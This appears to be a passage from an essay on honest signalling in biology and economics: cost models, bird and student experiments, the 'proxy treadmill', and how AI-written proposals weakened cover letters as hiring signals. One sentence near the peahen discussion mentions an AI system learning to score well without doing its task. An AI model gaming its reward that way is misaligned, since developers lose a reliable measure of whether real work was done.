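Even when honest signallers do waste something, they may waste less if they send more signals. The economists Bernheim and Bodoh-Creed show that, under fairly general conditions, the total waste shrinks towards zero as the number of visible choices grows. They were interested in social media, which make many more of people's choices visible. This might have been expected to increase the total waste, because people could distort more of their choices to impress others.

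Suppose people differ in wealth, t, and would each like to spend t on every one of N visible purchases. Spending a on an item instead lowers their satisfaction by (a − t)², and being thought one unit richer raises it by 1. With a single purchase, a typical person overspends by 0.5 and loses 0.25 in satisfaction. With ten purchases, anyone who wants to look richer has to overspend on all ten, because a single expensive watch among modest belongings would give them away. The same exaggeration then reduces satisfaction ten times as much, so people overspend by only 0.05 on each item, losing 0.0025 on each and 0.025 in total. For N purchases, the total loss is 1/(4N).

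Bernheim and Bodoh-Creed prove that waste falls at this rate, in proportion to 1/N, when people distort all their choices to the same degree. For a broader class of equilibria, they prove that it falls at least as fast as 1/√N, given a mild restriction on how observers interpret unexpected behaviour. Their model can also describe lying. If maintaining a falsehood takes enough separate lies, each with its own cost, being free to lie makes no difference.

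The result depends on people of different types wanting different things to begin with. If nobody wanted the purchases for their own sake, and spending a on one of them cost a²/t, then a hundred displays of 0.1 would cost as much as one display of 1, so adding signals would save nothing. The result can also fail if the audience grows along with the number of signals and a good impression becomes much more valuable as a result. It also assumes that each additional falsehood has its own cost. If one trick fakes all the signals at once, as in the earlier example of three channels, adding signals doesn't make exaggeration more costly.

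### Blue jays that paid to signal

*Why not lie?*, by the University of Minnesota biologists Polnaszek and Stephens, summarises a laboratory experiment on whether costs keep signals honest. Two trained blue jays sat in adjacent cages. A red light showed one bird, the sender, which of two conditions held. The other bird, the receiver, couldn't see the light. The sender hopped onto one of two perches, and the receiver chose a perch in response.

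In some of the trials Számadó and Penn describe, both birds earned food when the receiver's choice matched the true condition. In others, the receiver still earned food only for a match, but the sender wanted the same response whatever the true condition was. The experimenters also varied the cost of signalling by making the sender fly back and forth before it could use a perch.

When the birds' interests matched, the senders were honest regardless of how much extra flying signalling required. When their interests conflicted, senders often lied if signalling required little extra flying, and became more honest as it required more. Receivers followed the signals more often when the signals were reliable.

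In the experimenters' model, which explains this pattern, a favourable response is worth 1 to the sender when the signal is true and v when it is false, and the flights cost c in both cases. Signalling is honest if c lies between v and 1, so a cost is needed only when interests conflict and v is positive. Because only the benefit depends on whether the sender lied, the jays were in the same position as chicks that differ only in how much they want the food.

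The experiment shows that a cost can make signals more honest, but not that honest signallers have to bear one. The honest jays bore a cost because the experimenters designed it that way. Számadó and Penn point out that if the flights had been imposed only on birds sending a false signal, lying would have been just as unattractive and honest birds would have borne no cost. The receivers also couldn't see the flights, which fits poorly with Zahavi's idea that signallers prove their quality by visible waste.

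Számadó and Penn suggest the results fit the index hypothesis better, because the birds couldn't avoid the flights. That seems doubtful, since a jay willing to fly could still lie. Their doubts about extrapolating from trained birds to evolution are more convincing, because the red light that stood in for quality had nothing to do with how well a jay could fly.

### Students who earned money by signalling

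The experiment by Számadó and colleagues (2022) comes closer to separating the two explanations, because it varied what honest signallers paid independently of the difference between types. In it, 196 students at a university in Budapest played a signalling game for money. In each round the computer assigned players to be high-quality signallers, low-quality signallers or receivers. Signallers chose between two neutral symbols and earned 1,200 forints if the receiver gave them the resource. Receivers earned 1,200 forints for giving it to a high-quality signaller or refusing it to a low-quality one. Each group played three of the game's nine versions, for 20 rounds each.

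In the versions where the two symbols differed in price, a high-quality signaller either paid 100 forints to use the more expensive one, used it for free or received 100 forints for using it. The experimenters separately varied the size of the price difference. A signal counted as honest if the symbol matched the signaller's type.

| Extra cost of the expensive symbol | Honest signals | Decisions that followed the signal | Correct decisions |
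|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| 1,500 for both types | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| 200 for high quality, 1,500 for low quality | 71% | 66% | 58% |

Honesty rose clearly when the extra cost differed between types, but whether high-quality signallers paid, signalled for free or made money had little effect. Averaged over all the versions, 60%, 57% and 59% of signals were honest, respectively, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

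The students were still far from a perfect equilibrium. In the last rounds of the games with different extra costs, more than 90% of low-quality signallers used the cheap symbol, as the theory predicts, but only about 65% of high-quality signallers used the expensive one. Receivers made the correct decision 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The experiment refutes the idea that honest signallers must end up losing money, but not the idea that they must give something up. In one version, a high-quality signaller received 100 forints for the expensive symbol but could have had 300 for the other one. In the free version the choice was between nothing and 200, and in the costly version it was between paying 100 and receiving 100. An honest signaller therefore gave up 200 forints in all three versions. To test whether honest signallers must give something up, the experimenters would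 have had to offer high-quality signallers both symbols on equal terms while keeping the extra 1,500 forints for the others.

In the games where the expensive symbol cost everyone an extra 1,500, nobody should have used it, because it could bring in only 1,200. High-quality signallers nevertheless used it more often than low-quality ones. They could better afford to, since the cheap symbol paid them between 1,400 and 1,600 forints and paid the others nothing. This looks a little like Zahavi's rich man, who can waste what a poor man can't. But receivers did no better than chance in these games, so if the symbol was a display of wealth, it wasn't very useful to them. The experimenters didn't try a uniform extra cost below 1,200, which would have corresponded to the 0.9 in the two-type game.

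### How much of the dispute is about words

One reply to the critics is that "costly signalling" can properly include costs that only liars would incur. Chisausky and colleagues take this view, placing cost-free and costly honest signals on one scale. They also argue that it doesn't matter whether the cost comes from production, punishment or both. *Real-time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal*, a study of a cooperative fish, likewise allows the cost to be zero at equilibrium and includes punishment by receivers. In *Why are signals reliable?*, Polnaszek and Stephens (2015) replied to their own critics that costs can be necessary for honesty in some circumstances but not all, and that part of the disagreement is over terms.

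The critics have also changed their own usage. In 2015, Számadó and Penn wrote that critics of the handicap hypothesis classed their own models as "costly signalling". By 2026, they and a colleague wanted biologists to abandon that label. Economists may find this puzzling, because they would usually count a forgone benefit as an opportunity cost. In the example where a less able signaller earns 2 from a plain signal and 0.5 from an impressive one, they would say that the impressive signal costs it 1.5, so "trade-off" and "cost" describe the same thing.

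Számadó and colleagues (2026) argue that the distinction is more than verbal, because a cost is a single quantity, a trade-off is a relation between two, and the two ideas lead to different predictions. The first argument isn't very persuasive, since anyone who uses Spence's model compares costs with benefits. The second is stronger, at least against people who took "costly" literally. Biologists spent years measuring how much energy honest animals put into their signals, but those measurements can't show what keeps the signals honest.

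Even if we set aside how to define "cost", there is still a disagreement about evidence. To explain why a signal is honest, a biologist has to find out what would happen to an animal that faked it, usually by making one fake it, and measure what the faker would gain. We also don't know how often honest animals incur a substantial cost, and no model can settle that.

The distinction also matters to anyone who relies on a signal, because when honest signalling costs nothing, receivers can't see the deterrent or notice when it disappears. Suppose the less able in the two-type game find a way to cut their cost of signalling from 1.5 to 0.9. They would all start sending the signal, and it would become worthless. Receivers who watched only honest signallers would have had no warning, because nobody had been incurring the cost of 1.5.

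## The view that signals decay: the proxy treadmill

Anyone who finds an easier way to fake a signal gains, so we might expect most deterrents to wear away eventually. McCoy and Haig, in *Embryo Selection and Mate Choice* (2020), argue that biologists should expect this whenever they study honest signals. They compare mate choice to high-stakes testing in schools. After Texas introduced such tests, scores rose sharply, but pupils read no better than before. Natural selection likewise favours males that pass the females' tests, whether or not they are healthier.

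### How the treadmill turns

Suppose some female birds choose mates by how red their feathers are, and redness at first reflects health. These females get healthier mates than females who ignore redness, so the preference spreads. Then a mutation makes some males look 25% redder with the same amount of pigment, as the feather structures of some tanagers seem to do. These males attract more females than their health warrants, so the mutation spreads too. While it is spreading, redness is a less reliable sign of health, because a sickly male with the mutation can look as red as a healthy male without it.

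Females can respond by demanding feathers 25% redder than before, or by adding a second test, such as how vigorously a male dances. John and colleagues call the first response escalation and the second elaboration. Either one gives males something new to inflate, and the cycle starts again. McCoy and Haig named this cycle the proxy treadmill.

Raising the standard is enough if every male ends up with the mutation and it helps them all equally, since the healthiest male is then the reddest again. It isn't enough if sickly males exaggerate more than healthy ones. McCoy and Haig think they often will, because low-quality males have more to gain.

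McCoy and Haig argue that if only one female dropped a test that had stopped working, she would be worse off because her sons would attract fewer mates. For example, suppose redness no longer indicates health, but most females still insist on it, so a dull male gets half as many mates as a red one. Suppose also that vigorous dancers have sons who survive better, and that sons take after their fathers in everything. A female who ignored redness and chose a dull but vigorous dancer would have sons who survived better but got half as many mates as red males.

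| The mate she picks | Her sons' survival | Mates per surviving son | Mates per son born |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, not tested for dancing | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Dull, but a vigorous dancer | 60% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Red and a vigorous dancer | 60% | 1 | 0.6 |

A female does better if she adds the dancing test to the old one instead of replacing it. McCoy and Haig call the leftover preference "aesthetic residue". They compare it to Princeton University's attempt to stop grade inflation. Princeton began giving lower grades in 2004, but no comparable university followed, and it gave up in 2014. Critics had pointed out that low grades could hurt students applying for jobs, and some prospective students chose to study elsewhere.

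The argument works only while there are still dull males to avoid. Once every male is red, a female who ignores redness will have red sons anyway, so nothing stops the preference from fading. The table also leaves out the time it takes to test males twice. John and colleagues mention that a poor proxy might also linger because selection on the receivers is weak or because a better proxy takes too much effort to observe.

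### Fisher's runaway selection

Fisher's explanation of the peacock's train already included attractive sons. He also saw that the preference and the ornament could reinforce each other, a process biologists call runaway selection. A female with a strong preference for long trains tends to mate with a long-trained male, and their offspring tend to inherit both the preference and the train. Females that choose long trains therefore also help spread the preference for them. Both can grow until the train's harm to survival outweighs the extra matings it brings.

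John and colleagues treat runaway selection as one kind of proxy treadmill, but in Fisher's process no male has to cheat, and the ornament can be uninformative for most of its history. The treadmill requires a conflict of interest between choosy females and low-quality males. Unlike Fisher's process, it doesn't require genes for the preference and the ornament to be inherited together, but without some such link it's harder to explain why females keep using the old tests.

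### Hormones in early pregnancy

McCoy and Haig's most detailed case is human pregnancy. They chose it because biologists understand the genes behind many of the hormones involved, whereas courtship is messy and involves several senses at once. They cite estimates that at least 22% of human embryos, and perhaps more than 70%, die in the first month after conception. They see this as a test in which the mother's body stops investing in poor embryos early.

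An early pregnancy continues only if the corpus luteum, a temporary gland in the ovary, keeps producing the hormone progesterone. In most mammals, the mother's luteinizing hormone (LH) keeps the gland working. In humans, the gland needs more and more LH after ovulation, and if it doesn't get enough, the mother menstruates and loses the embryo. But human embryos release chorionic gonadotropin (CG), a hormone that acts on the gland in the same way as LH.

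McCoy and Haig reconstruct the history as follows. The first embryos to make CG got past whatever test existed before, which McCoy and Haig liken to a student forging an A+ on a report card. Mothers then evolved to require much more hormone. This made CG informative, since an embryo has to be good at building proteins to produce a lot of it. Embryos then evolved two ways to raise their CG without being any healthier:

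- They gained extra copies of a gene for the hormone. Humans have six copies in each set of chromosomes, and rhesus macaques have three.
- The hormone came to last longer in the mother's blood. LH has a half-life of about 21 to 25 minutes, while estimates for human CG range from 11 to 462 hours.

At a constant rate of production, the amount of a hormone in the blood is proportional to its half-life, so even the lowest of those estimates implies about 26 times as much hormone for the same production. Mothers presumably responded by requiring still more of it.

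Comparisons with other animals support this account. The ancestors of horses evolved CG independently, and it too outlasts LH, which disappears from a horse's circulation 5.7 times as fast. The amount of LH the gland requires does not rise steeply in groups of mammals whose embryos make no CG.

This is good evidence that the signal escalated, but weaker evidence that it decayed. An extra gene copy would have misled mothers while only some embryos had it. Once all embryos had it, differences in CG could reflect health again. McCoy and Haig say that receivers can reclaim a dishonest signal as an honest one. The order of events is also inferred from present-day genes and hormones.

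### Crabs, spiders and mongooses

Most of McCoy and Haig's examples from courtship document cheating, which is only the first half of a turn of the treadmill.

A male fiddler crab has one huge claw, which he uses for signalling and fighting. In one species, according to McCoy and Haig, 44% of males that lose this claw grow a replacement that is large but fragile. The replacement still works as a display but would be less useful in a fight.

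Male nursery web spiders offer females food wrapped in silk and mate while the female eats. In the research McCoy and Haig cite, males offered worthless gifts in 58% of field trials and 85% of laboratory trials. These cheats were not in poor condition and even gained weight. They also wrapped worthless gifts in more silk, which hid the contents and kept the female busy for longer. A female who judged gifts by their wrapping would do worse than one who ignored it, although some biologists had thought the silk was an honest signal of a male's quality.

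Dwarf mongooses scent-mark their surroundings and spend longer investigating higher marks, which larger animals should be better able to make. Undersized males place their marks higher than their size would predict, and small dogs similarly raise their legs at a steeper angle than large dogs. Mongooses typically do a handstand to mark. McCoy and Haig suggest that once every male did this, the height of a mark indicated size again, much as the formants of a roar still indicate size now that all red deer stags lower their larynxes.

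Comparing the long-tailed dance fly with a related species is something like comparing a signal before and after it decays. Female long-tailed dance flies compete for males, who bring them food. Males prefer females with swollen abdomens, which would normally mean that their eggs are well developed. But just before joining the mating swarm, females swallow air and inflate pouches on their abdomens, which completely hides how developed their eggs are. In the related species, which lacks pouches, abdomen size does reflect egg development.

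Sea lampreys come closest to showing a full turn of the treadmill. Their larvae give off a substance that guides migrating adults, and males evolved to produce it too, which attracted females. The substance then came to indicate a male's size and condition, and males increased production in their livers by up to 8,000 times. Small males have disproportionately large livers and make more of the substance than their size would suggest. Females became better at telling the males' version from the larvae's.

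Even here, biologists have inferred the sequence from living animals. McCoy and Haig acknowledge that demonstrating the treadmill would require reconstructing a trait's evolutionary history, which is difficult. But their theory makes predictions that biologists could test without that history. For example, species in which very few males mate should rely on more independent signals, and the mother's hormone receptors should have evolved unusually fast at the sites where CG binds.

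### Whether the cost stays fixed

McCoy and Haig write that honest signalling "is not an equilibrium state", whereas in Grafen's model it is. In *The determinants of proxy treadmilling in evolutionary models of reliable signals*, Harris (2024) attributes the disagreement to differences in what each side allows to change. His framework is the most direct link so far between signalling models and Goodhart's law.

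Harris tracks three quantities: how strongly receivers prefer the signal, how much signallers invest in it, and its marginal cost (the cost of making the signal slightly larger). Most signalling models, including Grafen's and the later one by Biernaskie and colleagues, treat marginal cost as a fixed property of the signal. But the pressure that makes signallers invest more should also favour those who find a less costly way to produce the same signal. Harris therefore compares how fast preference and marginal cost change relative to investment.

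| Preference changes | Marginal cost changes | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Much faster than investment | Much more slowly than investment | Costly signals can stay reliable, and receivers can ignore inflated ones |
| Much faster than investment | Faster than investment | Costly signals inflate as well, unless investment can rise only slowly |
| More slowly than investment | Much more slowly than investment | Inflated signals last longer, so the treadmill turns more slowly |

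Grafen's model belongs in the first row, and McCoy and Haig have something like the second in mind. Receivers in the last row, who rarely update their preferences, go through fewer rounds of the treadmill because they spend longer trusting a signal that has stopped working.

Zahavi had noticed part of this when he compared signals to a currency. Harris credits the Zahavis' book with an "inflation hypothesis", in which a signal's cost falls, the signal inflates and another replaces it. Harris says nobody has yet fully modelled these dynamics.

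It matters a great deal whose signalling cost falls, and a single marginal cost does not distinguish between signallers. The next table illustrates this with Spence's job market, where passing as able raises a worker's wage by 1. It gives the schooling requirements that separate able from less able workers as schooling becomes less costly.

| Cost of a unit of schooling to the less able | Cost to the able | Requirements that work | What the able spend |
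|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 to 4 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | None | – |

If the cost halves for everyone, employers have to double their requirement, but they can still tell the groups apart, and able workers bear no more cost than before. If the cost halves only for the less able, no requirement separates them from the able. Lowering the cost of a signal therefore doesn't necessarily make it less informative, but it can when the less able benefit most, which is one worry about job applications written with AI.

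Harris's framework also allows two readings of an index signal. On the first, the signal could grow, but growth is very costly and the cost hardly changes over time, so the index is just a costly signal. On the second, signallers can't change the signal's level at all, so cost has nothing to do with its reliability. To establish the second reading, a biologist would have to show that whatever limits the signal is unrelated to the cost of producing it. A stag's breastbone seems to meet this condition during his lifetime, because it stops the larynx from descending further however hard he tries. Over many generations the first reading may fit better, since deer could evolve longer necks at some cost.

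### Limits on producing and perceiving a signal

Harris, Daon and Nanjundiah (2020), in *The role of signaling constraints in defining optimal marginal costs of reliable signals*, simulated mate choice to find which marginal costs make a signal stable. They included limits, unrelated to a male's quality, on producing and perceiving the signal, and found that these limits affect the range of marginal costs over which a signal is informative.

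To see why such limits matter, suppose males have qualities from 1 to 5, and each does best with a display equal to his quality divided by the marginal cost. No male can display more than 10, and females can't distinguish displays that differ by less than 1. If the marginal cost is 0.1, every male would do best with a display of 10 or more, so they all display at 10. If the marginal cost is 10, their displays range from 0.1 to 0.5 and look the same to females. Females can tell all five apart only if the marginal cost is between about 0.44 and 1.

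In this example, a signal whose marginal cost keeps falling will eventually hit the ceiling and stop being informative, even if the cost falls equally for everyone. This qualifies the second row of the schooling table, which assumes that employers can always ask for more. In the simulations by Harris and colleagues, a preference for informative signals favours signals with suitable marginal costs. That gives Zahavi's idea of costly signals a narrower role, because receivers would favour signals costly enough to inform them rather than the costliest signals possible.

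### A signal that rises and collapses

Signals can also decay when costs are fixed. Van Doorn and Weissing (2006), in *Sexual Conflict and the Evolution of Female Preferences for Indicators of Male Quality*, modelled high- and low-quality males that can each evolve how much they invest in an ornament. In their main example, a high-quality male gets a 25% larger ornament from the same investment. At equilibrium, low-quality males invest 80% as much as high-quality males, and females are choosy enough to benefit from the difference.

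An equilibrium is no use if evolution never reaches it. When 40% of the genes for investment affected both kinds of male, the model settled down. When only 30% did, it went round in a cycle:

1. Females are not very choosy, and low-quality males happen to invest little. The ornament is then very informative, so females become choosier.
2. High-quality males quickly invest more. Low-quality males lag behind, because they are rare and selection seldom acts on genes that affect only them.
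3. Low-quality males catch up. Females become choosier still to keep telling the males apart, but choosiness has a cost of its own.
4. The cost of being choosy outgrows the benefit, and the preference collapses. High-quality males cut their investment at once, so for a while low-quality males have the higher investment. This pushes females to lose the preference completely, and the process starts again in the opposite direction.

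The first three steps resemble the treadmill, but the fourth doesn't, because females abandon the old test. The equations leave out the genetic link between preference and ornament that drives Fisher's process, and including it might have stopped the cycles. But the cycles were much the same when van Doorn and Weissing simulated individual animals with no limit on such links. They suggest that cycling could help to explain why so many lineages have lost their ornaments. Aesthetic residue may therefore be less permanent than McCoy and Haig suppose.

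The model is also hard to reconcile with Harris's first row, in which a fixed cost and quick receivers keep signals reliable. Van Doorn and Weissing describe earlier work which found that males and females reach the honest equilibrium if preference changes *slowly* compared with male investment. When preference changes quickly, it follows temporary differences between males, and this can stop the system from settling. Harris's rates help show which assumptions matter, but they don't reliably predict what will happen.

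Constant change makes elaborate displays easier to explain. Models that assume an equilibrium tend to predict that females should use only the single most reliable ornament. In van Doorn and Weissing's model, females can evolve preferences for redundant ornaments, or for many independent ones. Henshaw, Fromhage and Jones (2022) simulated preferences for several kinds of ornament at once, including Fisherian ornaments and indicators of quality, and all kinds evolved. A real display may well be a mixture, so we can infer little about its other parts from evidence that one is informative.

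### Signals that stay partly honest

A signal can decay without becoming worthless. Johnstone and Grafen (1993), in *Dishonesty and the handicap principle*, concluded that perfect honesty will almost never occur, and other models show how a signal can be stable even when some signallers cheat.

In the two-type game, for example, once the cost to the less able falls from 1.5 to 0.9, they all start signalling if receivers respond every time, because a response is worth 1 to them. But receivers could respond to only 90% of signals. A less able signaller would then gain 0.9 on average from signalling, which equals the cost, so it would do equally well by staying silent. Suppose also that a third of signallers are able, and that a receiver gains 1 by responding to an able signaller and loses 1 by responding to a less able one. If all of the able and half of the less able signal, half of all signals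 come from the able, so receivers do equally well by responding or not. At these rates, neither side can gain by changing its behaviour.

The signal still carries information in this outcome. Anyone who stays silent must be less able, and someone who signals is able half the time rather than a third. Quanta Magazine (2013) reports that Zollman, Bergstrom and Huttegger found partial honesty to be stable with both costly and cheap signals. Simulated populations could also reach partial honesty, whereas they are far from guaranteed to reach full honesty.

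However, a partly honest signal can be of very little use to the receiver. In the example, receivers gain nothing on average by responding to signals, so they would do just as well by ignoring them all. If the cost to the less able fell further, to 0.1, the same half of them would bluff, so the signal would remain as accurate as before. But receivers would respond to only 10% of signals, and the able would lose most of what they gained by signalling, which would make the signal nearly useless to everyone.

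Economists have a similar result for signals that vary by degree. In Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, a sender who finds lying costly almost always claims to be better than he would if the receiver knew the truth. The receiver can still tell many senders apart, but some of those at the top send the same highest messages, however costly lying is. Grade inflation works like this when the scale stops at A. Whether this overlap at the top matters depends on what the receiver needs. A university choosing the best applicants loses the information it needs most, but a mother's body that only has to reject the weakest embryos may lose nothing.

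Dishonesty also doesn't have to escalate forever. In the model in *The evolution of honest and dishonest signals of fighting ability*, dishonest signals settle at an average size, which is smaller if they are more costly to produce. John and colleagues accept that some costly signals may stay informative while they inflate. They claim only that equilibria may be temporary and that models of equilibria alone can leave out much of what happens, which is much easier to defend than McCoy and Haig's statement that honest signalling is not an equilibrium at all.

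### Whether the peahen has been misled

Nonacs, one of the commentators to whom John and colleagues reply, denies that runaway selection is a case of proxy failure. Nonacs argues that a peahen's evolutionary goal is to leave as many descendants as possible, and that having healthy sons is only one way to do it. Suppose a plain son has an 80% chance of surviving to father 2 chicks, while a long-trained son has a 50% chance of surviving to father 8. The plain son averages 1.6 chicks and the long-trained son 4. The train is then an accurate proxy for how many descendants she will leave, even if it indicates nothing about health.

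John and colleagues call this perspective completely valid, and reply that whether a proxy has failed depends on whose goal we consider. They imagine a second population of peafowl on another island, where a predator catches any male with an unusually long train. These birds would put less into display, so other things being equal they would be better off on average. Yet no peahen in the first population could gain if she alone preferred shorter trains.

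Nonacs agrees with McCoy and Haig more than it seems, since McCoy and Haig also use the value of attractive sons to explain why females can't drop an old test. But that value comes entirely from other females' preferences, so a receiver whose goal doesn't depend on what other receivers like has no such reason to keep a degraded proxy. If an AI system learns to score well without doing its task, the developer gains nothing from the high score and can change the reward signal without waiting for anyone else to do the same.

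## When faking becomes cheap: job applications written with AI

A signal's reliability depends largely on how hard it is to fake. Biologists rarely get to watch that difficulty change, but in hiring it fell almost overnight after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A cover letter written for a particular job used to take time and attention, but now anyone could get a language model, a program that generates text, to write one in seconds.

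The best evidence comes from Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs such as building a website and workers apply with a price and a written proposal. In April 2023 the site added a tool that generates a proposal from the job description and the worker's profile. Employers can't see who has used it.

### What employers paid for a tailored letter

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which attracted 2.7 million applications. They had a language model grade proposals on nine questions. Five covered tailoring, such as whether the worker had clearly read the job description and understood the task, and four covered general quality, such as grammar and relevant experience. Tailoring counted double, but a proposal nearly identical to another by the same worker got no marks for tailoring. Scores could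 range from 0 to 18.

Before ChatGPT, raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by $25.67, when the average bid was about $149. Employers valued the tailoring, since general quality made no clear difference to them.

Workers spent only about a minute and a half on the average application, including reading the job description. But the same worker tailored her proposals more when she spent longer on them, and hired workers who had spent longer on their applications were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Galdin and Silbert conclude that employers valued tailoring because it indicated effort, which they couldn't observe. The table shows what changed.

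| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that helps as much as one standard deviation more tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Increase in the chance of a five-star completion per extra point of score | 1.6 percentage points | 0.25 (may be zero) |
| Increase in that chance if a worker spends twice as long applying | 3.5 percentage points | 3.2 percentage points |

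Effort still predicted good work about as well as before, but proposals no longer showed it. Among proposals written with the site's tool, those that took longer to write scored lower. Scores were more spread out in 2024 than before ChatGPT, so employers could still tell proposals apart, but they could no longer learn much about the worker from the differences.

Other things also changed between the two periods these figures compare. For example, the number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63. Galdin and Silbert also know how a job turned out only for workers who got hired.

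### Workers with and without the tool

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, focused on the months around the launch of the site's tool. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans got it, which allowed a difference-in-differences design. This compares the change among those workers with the change among the others over the same period, so anything that affected both groups equally cancels out. GPT-4, a stronger model that anyone could pay to use, had come out a month earlier. Cui and colleagues had to assume that any difference in its effect on the two groups had stopped changing by the time the tool arrived.

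They measured tailoring by the overlap in distinctive words between a letter and the job description. Access to the tool raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations, and using it raised tailoring by 1.31. Weaker writers gained more. A worker whose earlier letters were one standard deviation more tailored than average gained a little under half as much as the average worker. Some of this may be regression to the mean, because the published regression doesn't compare strong and weak writers among those without access.

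After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from an employer before hiring) weakened by 52%, or 51% in the first version of the analysis, and the link with job offers disappeared. Employers reacted within a month, and those who had hired on the site before reacted more strongly.

Workers who didn't use the tool also lost out. The link with callbacks fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Some of the latter may have been written with ChatGPT, but employers who couldn't tell which letters were genuine seem to have trusted all of them less.

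It's less clear that the tool helped its users. In September 2025, Cui and colleagues reported that access to it raised a worker's chance of a callback. In their revision of November 2026, they put the increase at about 5% and called it only suggestive, because the result doesn't hold under plausible departures from the design's assumptions. They found no change in wages, or in the share of jobs that employers filled or workers completed, in the five months after the launch.

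### What Galdin and Silbert simulated

These observations don't show whether employers ended up hiring less able people, so Galdin and Silbert built a model to estimate this. In it, workers choose a price and how much effort to put into a proposal, and able workers find that effort easier, as in Spence's model. Galdin and Silbert fitted the model to data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market without informative proposals.

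In the simulation, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tend to need higher pay to take a job, so they are hired less often when employers choose mainly on price. Average wages fall by 5%. Workers are 4% worse off overall, even though they no longer spend effort on writing. Employers are less than 1% better off, because lower wages make up for hiring less able workers. The total benefit to workers and employers falls by 1%.

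Galdin and Silbert inferred ability from how much effort a worker put into a proposal, given what she stood to gain from the job, rather than from a test of her coding. If she tried harder than her likely gain would explain, they took this to mean that she found the effort easy, and counted her as able. Because their model assumes that able workers find tailoring easier, the results can't be evidence for it. The simulation is also an extreme case, since real employers in 2024 still put some value on tailoring.

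### Two experiments with recruiters

In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues (2026) got partly different results for full-time jobs. They asked 137 students at two Dutch universities to write a cover letter for an entry-level job at one of four large companies, and gave a random group access to ChatGPT. Recruiters from the companies graded the letters without knowing about the two groups.

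Letters from the ChatGPT group were better by about 0.22 standard deviations, which is only weak evidence of a difference in a sample this small. The weakest letters improved most, as on Freelancer.com. But recruiters were no keener to interview the people who had used ChatGPT. ChatGPT had improved the openings and closings, while recruiters cared most about the applicant's motivation and the clarity of the writing. Most students with ChatGPT asked it for help with the motivation section, but this had little effect. ChatGPT cut language errors by 39%, but its longer words made the letters harder to read.

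The two settings are more consistent than they look, because employers on Freelancer.com had also ignored general polish and paid for content specific to the job. But the site's tool could produce such content from a job description, whereas ChatGPT 3.5, which the students used, couldn't supply a convincing personal reason for wanting a job. I don't expect current models to have that limit.

 

In the second experiment, 401 recruiters graded a selection of these letters. Those who knew only that some letters had involved ChatGPT tried to guess which ones, and were right 49% of the time, no better than chance. Recruiters who knew exactly which letters had involved it gave strong human-written letters higher grades than the guessers did. Abbas Nejad and colleagues interpret this as a reward for writing unaided. But recruiters who had heard nothing about ChatGPT graded those same letters about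 as highly as the fully informed recruiters did. The guessers may therefore have given lower grades because they suspected ChatGPT had been used. That would fit the 36% fall on Freelancer.com, though the experiment included only two strong human-written letters.

### Lower cost or a smaller difference in cost

AI made tailoring less costly for everyone, and it may also have narrowed the gap in cost between able and less able workers. As with schooling in Spence's job market, employers can raise the standard if the cost falls equally for both groups, but no standard can separate them once their costs are equal. The table adds a case in which the gap narrows but doesn't close. Being taken for able is again worth 1 to any worker, and the employer sets the lowest standard of tailoring that the less able won't try to meet.

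| | Cost per unit, less able | Cost per unit, able | Standard | What the able spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AI cuts both costs equally | 0.1 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 |
| AI helps the less able more | 0.1 | 0.08 | 10 | 0.8 |

The amount able applicants spend depends only on the ratio of the two costs. In the third row, employers can still identify every able applicant, but these applicants spend more than they did by hand, even though each unit of tailoring costs them far less. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) shows that the cost of this extra signalling can exceed what AI saves. It also shows that AI companies can profit from improving their tools for less able applicants, because able applicants then have to buy more AI help to stand out.

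Galdin and Silbert's formulas have a similar implication. In their model, effort e costs a worker of ability a

e² / (2 exp(a)),

and the proposal's score rises with the logarithm of effort. Suppose AI divides this cost by 100 for everyone. If all workers then put in ten times the effort, they bear the same cost as before and their scores all rise by the same amount. Employers who expect the rise learn exactly as much as they used to. The simulation instead removes the cost entirely, which also removes the difference in cost, so it can't show which of the two mattered.

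AI seems to have weakened the signal by narrowing the difference in effort between stronger and weaker writers. Weaker writers gained more in both settings, and tailoring nearly stopped predicting good work, which it should have kept doing if everyone's effort had fallen in proportion. A proportional fall could still have ruined the signal by pushing everyone up to the same ceiling, since real letters can't become ten times as tailored. But scores in 2024 averaged 7.5 out of 18 and varied widely, which doesn't look like a ceiling. Part of that variation probably now reflects who used AI, which is a poor guide to ability for employers.

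This evidence is indirect, because a weak writer may be an excellent programmer. A better study would measure workers' ability separately, for example with a supervised coding test, and then record how long each takes to reach a given level of tailoring with and without AI. If AI cut everyone's time by the same proportion and letters still became uninformative, a ceiling would be the likely cause. If AI saved less able workers proportionally more time, the likely cause would be the narrower gap.

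Some writing tools don't seem to do this damage. Cui and colleagues cite an experiment by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton in which software that helped workers improve their own writing got more of them hired without making employers less satisfied. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) presents a model in which applicants' access to AI can either increase or decrease an evaluator's mistakes.

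### How the five explanations fare

Letters became less reliable as they became less wasteful, but this supports Zahavi less than it first appears to, because effort alone did not earn employers' trust. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a proposal also improved its general quality, and employers paid nothing extra for that improvement.

Spence's and Grafen's models fit better, because they predict that a signal fails when the less able can produce it almost as easily as the able. But the data don't establish that good workers found strong proposals easier to write in the first place. A worker who intends to finish a job gains more from winning it than one who may abandon it, so good workers may have written better proposals because they had more to gain, just as hungry chicks beg harder because they gain more from being fed.

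Tailoring also looked a little like an index signal, because a worker could hardly discuss the details of a job without reading its description. That stopped being true once software could read the description for the worker.

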